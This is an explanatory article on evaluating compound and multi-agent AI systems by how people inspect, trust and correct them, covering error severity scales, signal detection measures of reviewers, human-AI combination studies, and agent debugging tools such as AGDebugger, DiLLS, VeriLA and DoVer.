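# Evaluating compound AI systems by how people inspect, trust and correct them

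## Compound AI systems and what accuracy leaves out

A compound AI system does a task with several interacting parts, which may be language models, retrievers that search a collection of documents, tools such as a calculator or a web browser, or agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over several steps. Examples include a team of agents sharing a programming job and an airline's chat assistant that looks up the company's rules, queries a bookings database and then writes a reply. People who use such systems often have to check and repair the work. An evaluation can score the system's output alone, or it can have people use the system and measure whether they catch its mistakes, how much they trust it, and whether they can correct bad results.

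Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term "compound AI systems" to a 2024 post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research blog. In that post, Zaharia and colleagues argued that the best results in AI increasingly came from systems of several parts rather than from single models. Chen and colleagues define such a system by its language models, its other components, and the design that connects them. Under their definition, training a single model further does not make it compound, because no component is added. The term is still used loosely, and *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses "compound AI systems" and "AI agents" interchangeably. It helps to distinguish them, since an agent may be only one part of a larger system and a fault may lie in another part.

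### How an error reaches the answer

*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents a simple compound system as a directed acyclic graph, in which modules are joined by arrows that never loop back and each arrow carries one module's output to another as input. A later module usually cannot independently check whether its input is true, so it uses it as given. If five modules run in sequence, each does its own part correctly 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and no module repairs an earlier mistake, the whole chain gets the task right about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power).

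Real systems can do much worse than multiplying their components' accuracies suggests. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes the PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell blind children who is around them. Its developers combined a state-of-the-art model for locating people in an image with a face recogniser that had shown more than 90% accuracy. On realistic footage, in which people did not always face the camera, the combined system recognised 10% of them, although neither model had deteriorated. The recogniser was presumably getting input quite unlike the faces it had been tested on.

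Some faults of this kind don't show in the final answer. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) describe one in a system that retrieves documents and writes answers from them. Such systems turn documents and questions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and pick the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, but the system kept encoding questions with the old one. The retriever still returned its usual number of documents, but many were now irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Automatic checks on speed, uptime and error messages would have passed, and the fault was discovered only when a user complained. It requires no unusual conditions, but their collection of 150 incident reports is too small and mixed to show how common it is.

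### Errors that look right

For the person reading it, a fluent wrong answer is a different thing from an error message, though an accuracy score counts both as one failure. Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant*, grade errors by what the user can notice and do. They work on an Adobe assistant that answers marketers' questions from product documentation and from the customer's own data. Their scale has three classes:

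| Class | What the user meets |
|---|---|
| Severity 0 | The answer looks right but is wrong |
| Severity 1 | The answer looks wrong, and the user cannot recover |
| Severity 2 | The answer looks wrong, and the user can recover, usually by rephrasing the question |

The Adobe team aims to reduce Severity 0 errors, the worst class, to below 5%. A refusal to answer is annoying, but it ranks as less serious than a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

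Take two invented assistants that each answer 90 questions in 100 correctly. Assistant A makes eight errors of Severity 2 and one each of the other classes. Assistant B makes eight errors of Severity 0 and one each of the others. If users recover wherever recovery is possible, A's users finish with 98 right answers and one false belief, while B's users finish with 91 right answers and eight false beliefs. On a benchmark the assistants tie. (Real agents can come apart in a similar way: work on the READY framework compares two with nearly equal accuracy and unequal needs for human review.)

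The PeopleLens developers found the same asymmetry. When the glasses failed to identify someone because the camera was pointing at a chest, the child could respond to the feedback by looking up, which corrected the miss. When the glasses named people who had already left the room, the children were confused and had no similar way to correct the error. The developers therefore focused on measuring false identifications, particularly those that lasted three frames or more, and worried less about misses.

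Grading errors by severity also changes what counts as an improvement. In earlier work on the Adobe assistant, Maharaj and colleagues found that better explanations and interface changes could bring gains comparable to those from a better model. A link to the source passage can turn a Severity 0 error into one that a reader recognizes, even though it doesn't make the model more accurate.

Somebody has to decide whether an answer "looks right", and that depends on the reader, because an expert will notice errors that a novice will miss. Maharaj and colleagues break the judgement into a decision tree of narrower questions for annotators and send disagreements to experts. This makes the labels more consistent, but they are still annotators' estimates of what a user would notice, made without input from users.

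### Testing behaviour without people

Another reform keeps the testing automatic but changes what is tested. In *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks*, Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues (2025) argue that question sets written from documents follow the documents' structure more than users' needs. They borrow a software engineering practice in which developers describe a situation and the behaviour they expect in it. One specification for an airline assistant is roughly that when a user asks for flight times between cities in different time zones, the assistant should notice the difference, convert the times, and report both in the user's own zone.

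A language model drafts 300 such specifications from a description of the system. An algorithm then picks 30 that differ from one another and cover many of the documents. The method keeps those with enough source material, typically 10 to 15. For each, it generates ten conversations of seven questions, taking the expected answers from chains of related documents. A second language model compares the system's answers with the expected ones and marks each right or wrong.

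The assistants failed more often on these scenarios than on standard benchmarks. An airline assistant running on GPT-4o failed 78.6% of the questions in the time-zone scenario. A celebrity-trivia assistant failed 24.6% of the questions in QuAC, a human-written benchmark, but 63.2% of those about celebrities' political influence. Bhagat and colleagues claim failure rates twice those of human-written datasets, though part of that gap comes from comparing hard scenarios with a benchmark's overall average. When they held the source documents fixed and had humans grade the answers, the failure rates were 32% against 22% for celebrity trivia and 44% against 32% for sports, which is still a clear relative difference of about 40%. The automatic grading also calls for some caution, because GPT-4o's verdicts correlated with human ones at only 0.54 and 0.50 in the two trivia domains, and Claude 3.5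 Sonnet's at 0.70 and 0.61.

The method finds weaknesses that an average hides and shows developers when they occur, but it doesn't test how users deal with errors. People helped check the generated questions and grade some of the answers, but nobody used the assistant and tried to work out whether it was wrong. A garbled flight time therefore counts the same as a plausible one that is an hour off, though a user would notice the garbled one more easily. Bhagat and colleagues grant that collecting real user interactions would be a more authentic test, but they avoid depending on it because it scales badly. *Beyond Component Testing*, a 2026 survey of how researchers validate agents, places 105 of its 262 papers under behavioural validation and finds that most of that work also targets task success or broad scores for the process.

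### Inspection, trust and reliance

Inspection is looking for evidence about whether an output, or a step on the way to it, is right. The evidence may be in the answer or in the trace, which is the record of a run that the system shows the person (its plan, messages, actions, tool results and screenshots). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats noticing the relevant cues as a precondition of successful monitoring, and attributes failures to bad interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention or training. But the cues must also be present in what the person inspects. In the retrieval fault above, rereading the fluent answer would not show the user whether it was right, but checking the retrieved documents might.

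Correction means changing a plan, step, message or output to make the result right. It requires more than inspection does. A traveller may see that a flight time is absurd without knowing whether the database, the time-zone conversion or the final write-up went wrong.

To measure how well people inspect a system's work, researchers need to know which errors it contains, so many use planted errors, which they add to the work themselves. Without planted errors, they must find every natural error before they can compute anyone's success rate, and any error that both they and the participants miss goes uncounted. Engineers test automatic safeguards in much the same way as these user studies test people. Paul and Nandy injected 23 kinds of fault into a six-part test system, including the silent swap of an embedding model, to see which safeguards would respond.

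Trust is a person's belief that the system will do well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how the person acts on the output, by accepting, changing or rejecting it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) takes the distinction from Lee and See, who defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that an observer can record directly. The two don't always match, since a person may use a tool they distrust to meet a deadline, or trust a tool and still check every line of its output.

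In a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, without showing any ability to tell its good advice from its bad. A rise in reported trust is therefore not obviously good news. If the system errs as often as before, more trust may just mean more errors accepted. The better target is appropriate reliance, which means accepting output that is right and rejecting or correcting output that is wrong. Two questions, whether the output was right and what the person did with it, give four cases:

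| | Person accepts | Person rejects or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (a false alarm) |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance (a miss) | Appropriate reliance (a detection) |

One reasonable objection to this table is that people who would have reached the right answer alone, and who accept the same answer from an AI system, land in the top left cell without having judged the system. Many experimenters therefore record the participant's own answer before showing the AI's, then examine what happens when the two disagree. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a sequence like this. The method suits diagnosis from an image but not compound systems, because someone who asks an agent to read forty web pages normally hasn't read them first. For delegated work, the four-case table is often the best researchers can get, and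 planting errors ensures that there are cases in its bottom row.

### Detection, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

Two rates summarise the table. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects. Both are necessary because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing the pair with signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception. The theory pictures a reviewer who gets, from each output, some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the reviewer flags an output once the evidence passes a threshold. Two numbers describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written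 d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in units of their spread. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the detection rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which assume that both distributions have the same spread:

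$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr)$$

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. z(0.5) is 0, higher rates give positive values, and lower rates give negative ones. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell correct output from incorrect output. A positive c means the reviewer needs a good deal of evidence before flagging anything, and a negative c means the reviewer flags things on little evidence.

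In a hypothetical case, a system produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer flags 12 of the wrong outputs and 8 of the right ones. The detection rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%. Since z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28, d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5. The reviewer therefore has a real but limited ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and leans towards accepting outputs. If the reviewer corrects the 12 flagged errors without breaking the 8 correct outputs, final accuracy rises from 80% to 92%.

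If the reviewer's corrections turn the eight good outputs into bad ones, final accuracy is 84%, and most of the review's benefit is lost. Evaluations therefore need to measure detection and correction separately.

Product teams often have only the acceptance rate, which in this case is 80%. It happens to equal the system's accuracy, and a hopeful manager might conclude that people accept exactly what they should. Three quite different reviewers would produce the same figure:

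| Reviewer, each accepting 80 of 100 outputs | Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | Right outputs flagged (of 80) | d′ | Accuracy after perfect repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at random | 4 | 16 | 0 | 84% |
| The reviewer above | 12 | 8 | about 1.5 | 92% |
| Flags exactly the errors | 20 | 0 | no finite value | 100% |

The acceptance rate can be the same for a user who accepts answers at random and one who accepts only correct answers. Better measures, such as the detection rate (the share of errors that users catch), are still imprecise on small samples. If users catch 12 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%. In real use, errors may be so rare that collecting 20 takes a long time.

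The two rates already contain the information in d′ and c, but these measures are useful mainly because they separate changes in sensitivity from changes in threshold, which call for different remedies. If the reviewer's sensitivity stays at 1.5 and the threshold moves to the midpoint, the detection rate rises to about 78% and the false alarm rate to about 22%. The reviewer now catches nearly 16 of the 20 errors but has to work through 33 flagged outputs instead of 20. The reviewer flags outputs more readily but is no better at telling errors from correct outputs. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much effort a needless check takes.

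Training can also make people better at telling real images from fake ones, rather than just more inclined to call images fake. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training in spotting AI-generated images raised analysts' d′ by 0.36, while their criterion moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12. The same distinction applies to traces. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used AI models as the reviewers, sets out two rival predictions about longer and more elaborate traces: they could lull the reviewer and lower d′, or they could give the reviewer more to doubt and shift the criterion towards rejection. Counting rejections alone would mix the two effects.

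### Whether the combination beats its parts

All this assumes that adding a person is worth the effort, but the average result from an older body of experiments is discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Some of that deficit may be an artefact, since choosing the better of two noisy averages tends to select one that is high by chance, but this probably doesn't account for all of it.

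The average hides a sharp split. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI alone outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One research team happened to produce both patterns with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
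| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, and people who are bad at it do not. This is a hypothesis about d′, which their meta-analysis did not measure.

The effect also depended on the kind of task. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The estimated gain came from only 34 effect sizes and could have been zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no detectable difference on average, which suggests that showing people more may not be enough. Results varied enormously between experiments, which tested an earlier generation of tools. About 85% of the effects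 came from choices among predefined answers, mostly with the AI giving input and a person making the final decision, which is quite different from supervising an agent through a long run.

Later work has mostly confirmed the difficulty and begun to show where it lies. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Alex Moehring describes disappointing results from giving AI to human fact-checkers and to radiologists. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets that include skin-cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and the checking of news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people, they took its advice only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. As error detection, this is an 80% detection rate with a 66% false-alarm rate, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4.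 (Berger and colleagues count accepting good advice as the hit, so their criterion has the opposite sign to the one above.) People mostly kept their own view and were only slightly more willing to give it up when the AI was right.

Berger and colleagues propose no longer asking for that judgement. Instead, a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. In their reanalysis, this method beat ordinary advice on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It works because each case has a short answer that two parties can reach independently. If an agent has spent an hour booking a trip or rewriting a program, getting an independent second answer would mean doing the job again.

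## Debugging a team of agents: AGDebugger and similar tools

When a long run goes wrong, someone can find the point where it did, change something there, and let the agents carry on, which takes less work than starting over. Developers who build teams of agents do this all the time, and researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University built AGDebugger, an open-source tool, to make it easier.

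Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, first interviewed five Microsoft developers who had used AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents. The agents might exchange 50 to 100 messages or more on a single task, and the developers printed everything to the console, saved it as one text file and read it afterwards. They wanted something like the breakpoints in an ordinary debugger, which pause a program at a chosen point so the programmer can inspect it. They said agents often made a reasonable plan, carried out the first few steps and then got stuck on one. To test a fix for that step, a developer had to restart the whole run and wait for it to reach that step again. The error might not recur, because language models don't give the same output every time.

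### Rewinding a conversation between agents

A failed run from the study shows how the tool works. The task was to find the number of at bats in the 1977 regular season for the Yankee who had the most walks that season. It comes from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files or write code. Magentic-One, Microsoft's team of five agents, attempted it. An Orchestrator plans and gives instructions, a Web Surfer operates a browser, and the other three read files, write code and run it. After 71 messages totaling about 6,400 words, the team gave a wrong number. The correct answer is 519.

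AGDebugger shows the developer those messages, each with its sender and recipient, along with "thoughts" that an agent logs but doesn't send to the others. New messages wait in a queue, which the developer can run, pause or step through one message at a time. The developer can also add a message to one agent or all of them. Suppose the developer suspects the Orchestrator's instruction to find the player with the most walks and report his at bats, after which the Web Surfer misread the table. The developer can rewrite the instruction to tell the Web Surfer to sort the table by walks and report the first row. When the developer saves the edit, AGDebugger returns the agents to their state just before that message and delivers the new version. It keeps the old conversation and opens the new one as a branch beside it. An overview shows each branch as a column of coloured blocks, with a tick or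 a cross to show whether the answer was right. The developer can also reset without editing anything, to see whether the agents do better on a second try.

AGDebugger saves a checkpoint of every agent before each message so that users can return to an earlier point in the conversation. Cutting the transcript short wouldn't be enough, because the agents also have state outside it, such as the page the browser is on. For the Web Surfer, the checkpoint stores the page's address and scroll position, but not the scripts running in the page or anything on the website's servers. Epperson and colleagues call this "good enough", since the agent will look at the page again before acting. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

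### What fourteen people did with it

The evaluation had two parts, with different people in each. In the first, six people from Microsoft spent 15 minutes on each of two failed runs. All six had computer science backgrounds and experience with language models. They used the full tool for one run and a version without resets or the overview for the other, and they wrote down the errors they found and suggested fixes. Epperson and colleagues judged the descriptions equally good in both conditions, though five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly for its editing and resets. Participants read for about ten of the 15 minutes before they tried an edit, which left little time for experiments to improve the diagnosis.

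All the participants knew from the start that the run had failed and what the right answer was, so the study didn't test whether people would notice such a failure themselves. This might have been hard in the baseball run, because the agents tended to return the statistics of a famous player from the same team, which were wrong but plausible.

In the second part, eight more people each received one failed run, a list of the errors the first group had found, and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer. The researchers recorded their edits, asked them to think aloud, collected their ratings, and interviewed them. Two of the eight got the agents to the correct answer.

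Across the eight sessions, people edited messages 24 times. Fourteen edits made an instruction more specific, like the one about sorting the table. Five reduced an instruction to a simpler subtask, and five changed the plan altogether, for example by telling the agents to look for a Python library with baseball statistics. Nobody changed the agents' configuration (their standing instructions or underlying model), apparently because they feared breaking something they didn't understand. Some reasonable edits also went wrong because people didn't know how the agents worked. Several people, for example, told the Web Surfer to visit more than one site before replying, but it handles only one task per instruction.

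Participants rated the resets 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, despite only two successes in eight. They said that changing a message and watching the result helped them understand why the agents were failing. This is plausible, since a developer can learn a lot from a repair that doesn't work, but the only evidence is their own accounts, because nobody tested their diagnoses before and after the experiments. Everyone in the second part had resets, so there is no baseline for the two successes. The study also didn't test whether a successful edit would work a second time or help on another task.

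Participants often couldn't tell if an edit had done anything. An agent receives the changed message along with a long history, and it may keep following the history. After several rounds, one person resorted to typing "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE". The two people who succeeded had both edited messages near the beginning, where there was less history to outweigh the change. Epperson and colleagues point out that a better result after an edit could be luck, and they suggest running the same edit several times.

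### Opinions and failures found

Two later tools aim to make the logs easier to read. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners at their multinational organisation, including two domain experts with little knowledge of AI, and then designed a tool for people of mixed backgrounds. It turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, and lets users comment on outputs and edit the agents' prompts. A language model also judges whether each output met the task's goal.

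For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight practitioners and built a tool that shows a run in three layers: the plans and how far each one got, the steps taken for each action in a plan, and the raw log. Much of the information in the first two layers comes from asking the agents to report on their own progress.

| Study | People and time | Compared with | What they thought | What they achieved |
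|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGDebugger, finding errors | 6 people, 15 minutes a run | The tool without resets or overview | 5 of 6 preferred the full tool | Equally good error descriptions |
| AGDebugger, steering | 8 people, 30 minutes | Nothing | Resets rated 4.9 out of 5 | 2 of 8 reached the right answer |
| XAGEN | 8 people, 20 minutes a task | Raw logs plus AgentOps, a commercial monitoring dashboard | Higher ratings on all four scales | No measure |
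| DiLLS | 12 people, 20 minutes a run | The raw log in time order | Confidence 4.50 against 3.42 out of 5 | 3.67 failures reported against 2.25 |

Every participant in the XAGEN and DiLLS studies used both the new tool and the baseline. This removes differences between people from the comparison, which helps when a study has so few participants.

In the XAGEN study, Wang and colleagues deliberately set up the two workflows to produce bad work, such as a web page without its styling and a literature table that listed only authors, years and links. They could have counted how many of these planted errors each participant fixed. Instead, they asked participants about understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and left the time to find errors and the accuracy of corrections to a later study. The participants all worked in the organisation that had built the tool, which probably affected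 their ratings.

Some participants in the sessions relied on the language model's criticisms enough to copy them straight into their new prompts, and one found its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Copying is efficient when the criticism is sound, but it passes any mistake in the criticism to another part of the system. Wang and colleagues had not yet tested how often the model's criticisms were right.

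Sheng and colleagues asked developers of multi-agent systems to examine Magentic-One's failures on four GAIA questions. The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures per run with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log alone, a statistically significant difference. The gains were clearest for bad plans and for planned actions that the agents skipped, which are hard to spot when the plan and its execution are far apart in a log.

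But these are failures that participants reported, and there was no answer key to check them against. Sheng and colleagues say they couldn't supply one because diagnosis depends so much on experience and opinion. A false alarm therefore counts as much as a correct detection, and a tool could raise the number just by making people more willing to call something a failure. Participants did have to point to evidence for each claim, which should have removed the least plausible ones.

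Agreement between participants offers some further support. Three people examined each run in each condition, and all three reported the same failure in 58% of cases with DiLLS and 20% with the log. However, DiLLS marks failed actions with an icon, which weakens this evidence. People who follow the same icons will agree even if the icons are wrong, and will probably feel more confident too.

A real error in a trace may also be unrelated to the failure. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used a language model to look for local errors in 1,828 traces from several multi-agent systems, with people auditing a sample, and found at least one error in 54.3% of the successful runs. Agents often correct an error or work around it. A developer using DiLLS could list four real errors in a failed run and still miss the one that caused the failure.

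Scoring people against known answers can show a smaller benefit. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a debugger for programming agents, with breakpoints and live editing much like AGDebugger's, and a study of twelve people. Their mean score for interpreting what an agent had done was 67% with the tool and 64% without it, a negligible difference for such a small sample. The study also reports an improvement in finding bugs in the agent's own program, from a baseline of only 17%.

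### VeriLA: checking each agent against a human standard

With all of these tools, someone still has to go through the run. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) is meant to reduce that work by flagging the agents whose output probably falls short, so that a person can inspect those first.

Practitioners first write down each agent's purpose, input, expected output, and criteria for a good output. A planning agent then splits a question into subtasks. In one example, the question is how much a woman earns each day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. One agent picks out the numbers, another subtracts the three, another subtracts the four, and a last one multiplies by the price. A language model scores each output on the human-written criteria. For subtraction, these are whether the result is correct, whether it has the right format, and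 whether the agent had enough context to do the calculation. A small conventional classifier then predicts whether the agent failed, using 26 features that cover these scores, signs of the agent's uncertainty, and its position in the plan. Combining the predictions for each task gives a ranking of tasks by risk, so a person with limited time can start with the riskiest.

The context criterion helps separate an agent's own mistake from one it inherited. If the first subtraction is wrong, VeriLA would ideally report three failures but show that only one of the failing agents had what it needed.

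On four sets of mathematical problems, the classifier averaged 0.88 accuracy, and removing the human-written criteria lowered accuracy more than removing any other group of features. People also labelled the outputs as successes or failures. For the largest set, which contained grade-school word problems, three crowd workers labelled each of 1,975 subtasks. They agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so Sung and colleagues kept the 973 subtasks on which all three gave the same label. The three authors labelled the other sets themselves.

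This makes the classifier's 0.88 accuracy higher than it would be in use. For the word problems, the test includes only outputs that people easily agreed on, and a reviewer presumably needs the most help with the others. Sung and colleagues also removed invalid plans by hand before the agents ran, so the classifier was never tested on the bad planning that DiLLS's users found so often. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. If seven subtasks in eight were fine, a classifier that passed every subtask would score 0.875.

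Nobody used VeriLA to inspect anything, so the claim that it saves effort remains a guess, though a reasonable one. Sung and colleagues planned a study comparing people with and without the tool. A fair test would record how long people took and how many failures they caught, including those the classifier had missed.

### When several repairs work

The mistake in the egg problem is easy to locate. Conversations between agents are messier, yet benchmarks for locating faults generally assume that each failed run has one decisive step. Who&When, the best known of these benchmarks, defines it as the earliest step at which replacing a wrong action with a right one would have made the run succeed. Annotators chose that step by reading the logs. The best language models then available identified the same step less than 10% of the time.

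Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, found that part of the trouble lay in the test. Numbering the steps and giving the model the annotators' instructions raised GPT-4o's score on the harder half of the benchmark from 6% to 24%. They then rechecked the labels of 29 runs on GAIA questions and thought 14 of them doubtful. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, the blame belonged to two agents jointly. In seven, Ma and colleagues could see no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

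One run shows the first two. The agents had to find a picture in a NASA archive from a particular week in 2015. They first tried scrolling through the archive, and the benchmark labels step 32 of that attempt as the decisive error. Then they made a new plan and tried the site's calendar. The Orchestrator told the Web Surfer to click a control that didn't exist, and the Web Surfer clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. The agents made two more attempts after that. Fixing any of the four attempts might have rescued the run, and in the calendar attempt it is hard to say which agent should have behaved differently.

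A score based on a single label penalises good answers here. If a developer names a step in the calendar attempt, fixes it and gets the right picture, the benchmark still marks the diagnosis wrong. The penalty also affects some models more than others. On the 15 runs with solid labels, GPT-5 named the labelled step 53% of the time and GPT-4o 44%. On the 14 doubtful ones, GPT-5 named it 7% of the time and GPT-4o 24%. Pooling all 29 runs puts GPT-4o slightly ahead, at about 34% against 31%, although GPT-5 did better on the runs with solid labels. The samples are small, but a study that ranked debugging tools by how often their users named the labelled step could get the ranking wrong in the same way.

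One can defend the single label because the definition specifies the earliest error. Even if five repairs would work, only one comes first, and *ReCast* (2026) still takes the earliest decisive error as the unique root cause of a failed run. This convention makes the target unique but not easy to find, because an annotator has to judge what would have happened after a correction at each earlier step, and the log records only the original run.

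Other researchers no longer label each failure with a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several plausible causes for a failure, and finds that models that scored close to random against single labels do well when they may give several answers. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) defines the target as a set of minimal repairs, meaning repairs that stop working if any part is left out. This separates two situations that a single label treats alike. Suppose a run has two faulty messages, u and v. If correcting either one is enough, the set holds two repairs, {u} and {v}, and a developer who finds either has solved the problem. If both need correcting, the set holds one repair, {u, v}, and a developer who finds only u still has to find v.

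### Rerunning as a test of a repair

Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, tests whether a repair works instead of asking where the fault was. It automates what AGDebugger's users did by hand, and for Magentic-One it runs on AGDebugger's checkpoints. A language model divides a failed run into its separate attempts, proposes a fault in each, and edits the plan or an instruction at that point. The agents then continue from there, three times for each edit. DoVer counts the suspected fault as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two runs but still got hardly any further.

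On the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When, 17.6% of DoVer's reruns succeeded. Asking the model to criticise the final answer and try again fixed none of the 26, which fits the AGDebugger study, where the two successful edits came early. But DoVer could neither validate nor refute 58% of the suspected faults, mostly because the agents didn't carry out the edits. One edit required a jump to the bottom of a page by the Web Surfer, which had no tool for that. After the researchers added one and improved the Web Surfer's handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three runs that had been inconclusive.

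A rerun needs no label for the faulty step, and it credits any repair that works. It can still mislead, because the agents might have succeeded on a second try without help. Huang and colleagues measured this by restarting failed runs at a local error, once with the error corrected and once with nothing changed:

| System and task | Unchanged restarts that succeeded | Corrected restarts that succeeded |
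|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, grade-school mathematics (GSMPlus) | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% |

The corrections were clearly responsible for MetaGPT's repairs. Most of MathChat's apparent repairs would have happened without the corrections, and the remaining difference could be chance. DoVer's best result, success in 49.0% of reruns, was also for MathChat on GSMPlus, and Ma and colleagues report no unchanged reruns for comparison. The two studies used different models and repairs, so one can't simply subtract 42 from 49, but the 49% is weak evidence that DoVer had found the faults. DoVer's 17.6% on GAIA is stronger evidence because Magentic-One so rarely recovered there unaided.

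Testing an edit with three runs doesn't rule out luck. If a failed run has a 42% chance of succeeding when rerun unchanged, a useless edit will pass a two-out-of-three test about 38% of the time. A developer may also discard a good diagnosis because a sound repair gave a wrong answer on its only rerun. When Huang and colleagues restarted successful Magentic-One runs on GAIA without changing anything, only 36.7% succeeded again.

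The remedy is to repeat the run both with and without the repair. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in a benchmark for AI models that diagnose failed agents. The diagnosing model picks a step t and proposes an action a′ to replace the agent's original action a. The agent then continues k times after each, and the score is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{\text{successes with } a'}{k} - \frac{\text{successes with } a}{k}$$

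Canale and Soulis set k to 5 and call the unchanged runs a placebo. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points on average over 62 failures. With five runs on each side, the score for any one failure moves in steps of 20 points, which is fine for an average but coarse for a developer with a single broken run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes a similar approach and measures how resampling a step shifts the whole distribution of outcomes. A developer could make the comparison in AGDebugger, because its reset button works without an edit, but the AGDebugger study didn't record the results of unedited resets.

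A repair can also rescue a run without correcting any fault, because the new instruction could hint at the answer. The language model that writes DoVer's edits is shown the correct answer, and AGDebugger's participants knew the correct answer too. Canale and Soulis guard against this by allowing only one replacement action and discarding or shortening any free text in it, so that the diagnosing model can't pass the agent a plan.

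Even a legitimate repair may work around the fault without fixing it. Telling the agents to use a Python library might produce the right baseball statistic, but the Web Surfer would still be unable to read a table and will misread the next one. Canale and Soulis accept that their score credits an effective intervention even if it doesn't address the original cause. That is enough for someone who wants only this one answer, but a developer who wants the system to stop failing has to try the repair on other tasks. Neither the AGDebugger study nor DoVer's experiments did this.

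Finally, rerunning depends on the agents being able to return to the same situation. Canale and Soulis built a simulated online shop to make this possible. Before each test, their program replays every earlier action and checks that every result is the same. The agents in the AGDebugger and DoVer studies worked mostly on the open web, where a page may have changed since the first run.

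## Letting users correct the plan and the steps

AGDebugger's users went back into runs that had already failed. A user can also step in earlier, by changing an agent's plan before it starts or its actions while it works. An early fix avoids a wasted run, but the user doesn't yet know whether anything is wrong, and editing a good plan can ruin it.

### Six everyday tasks, four levels of involvement

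*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user intervention in both the plan and the steps with 248 people from the recruitment site Prolific. An agent wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, such as setting alarms or booking flights, then carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plan, one could check each action as the agent proposed it, one could do both, and one could do neither. Each group had 60 to 64 people, and everyone did the same six tasks.

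Participants allowed to edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps. Those allowed to check the actions could approve each action, comment on it so that the agent tried again, or pick a different action and fill in its details themselves.

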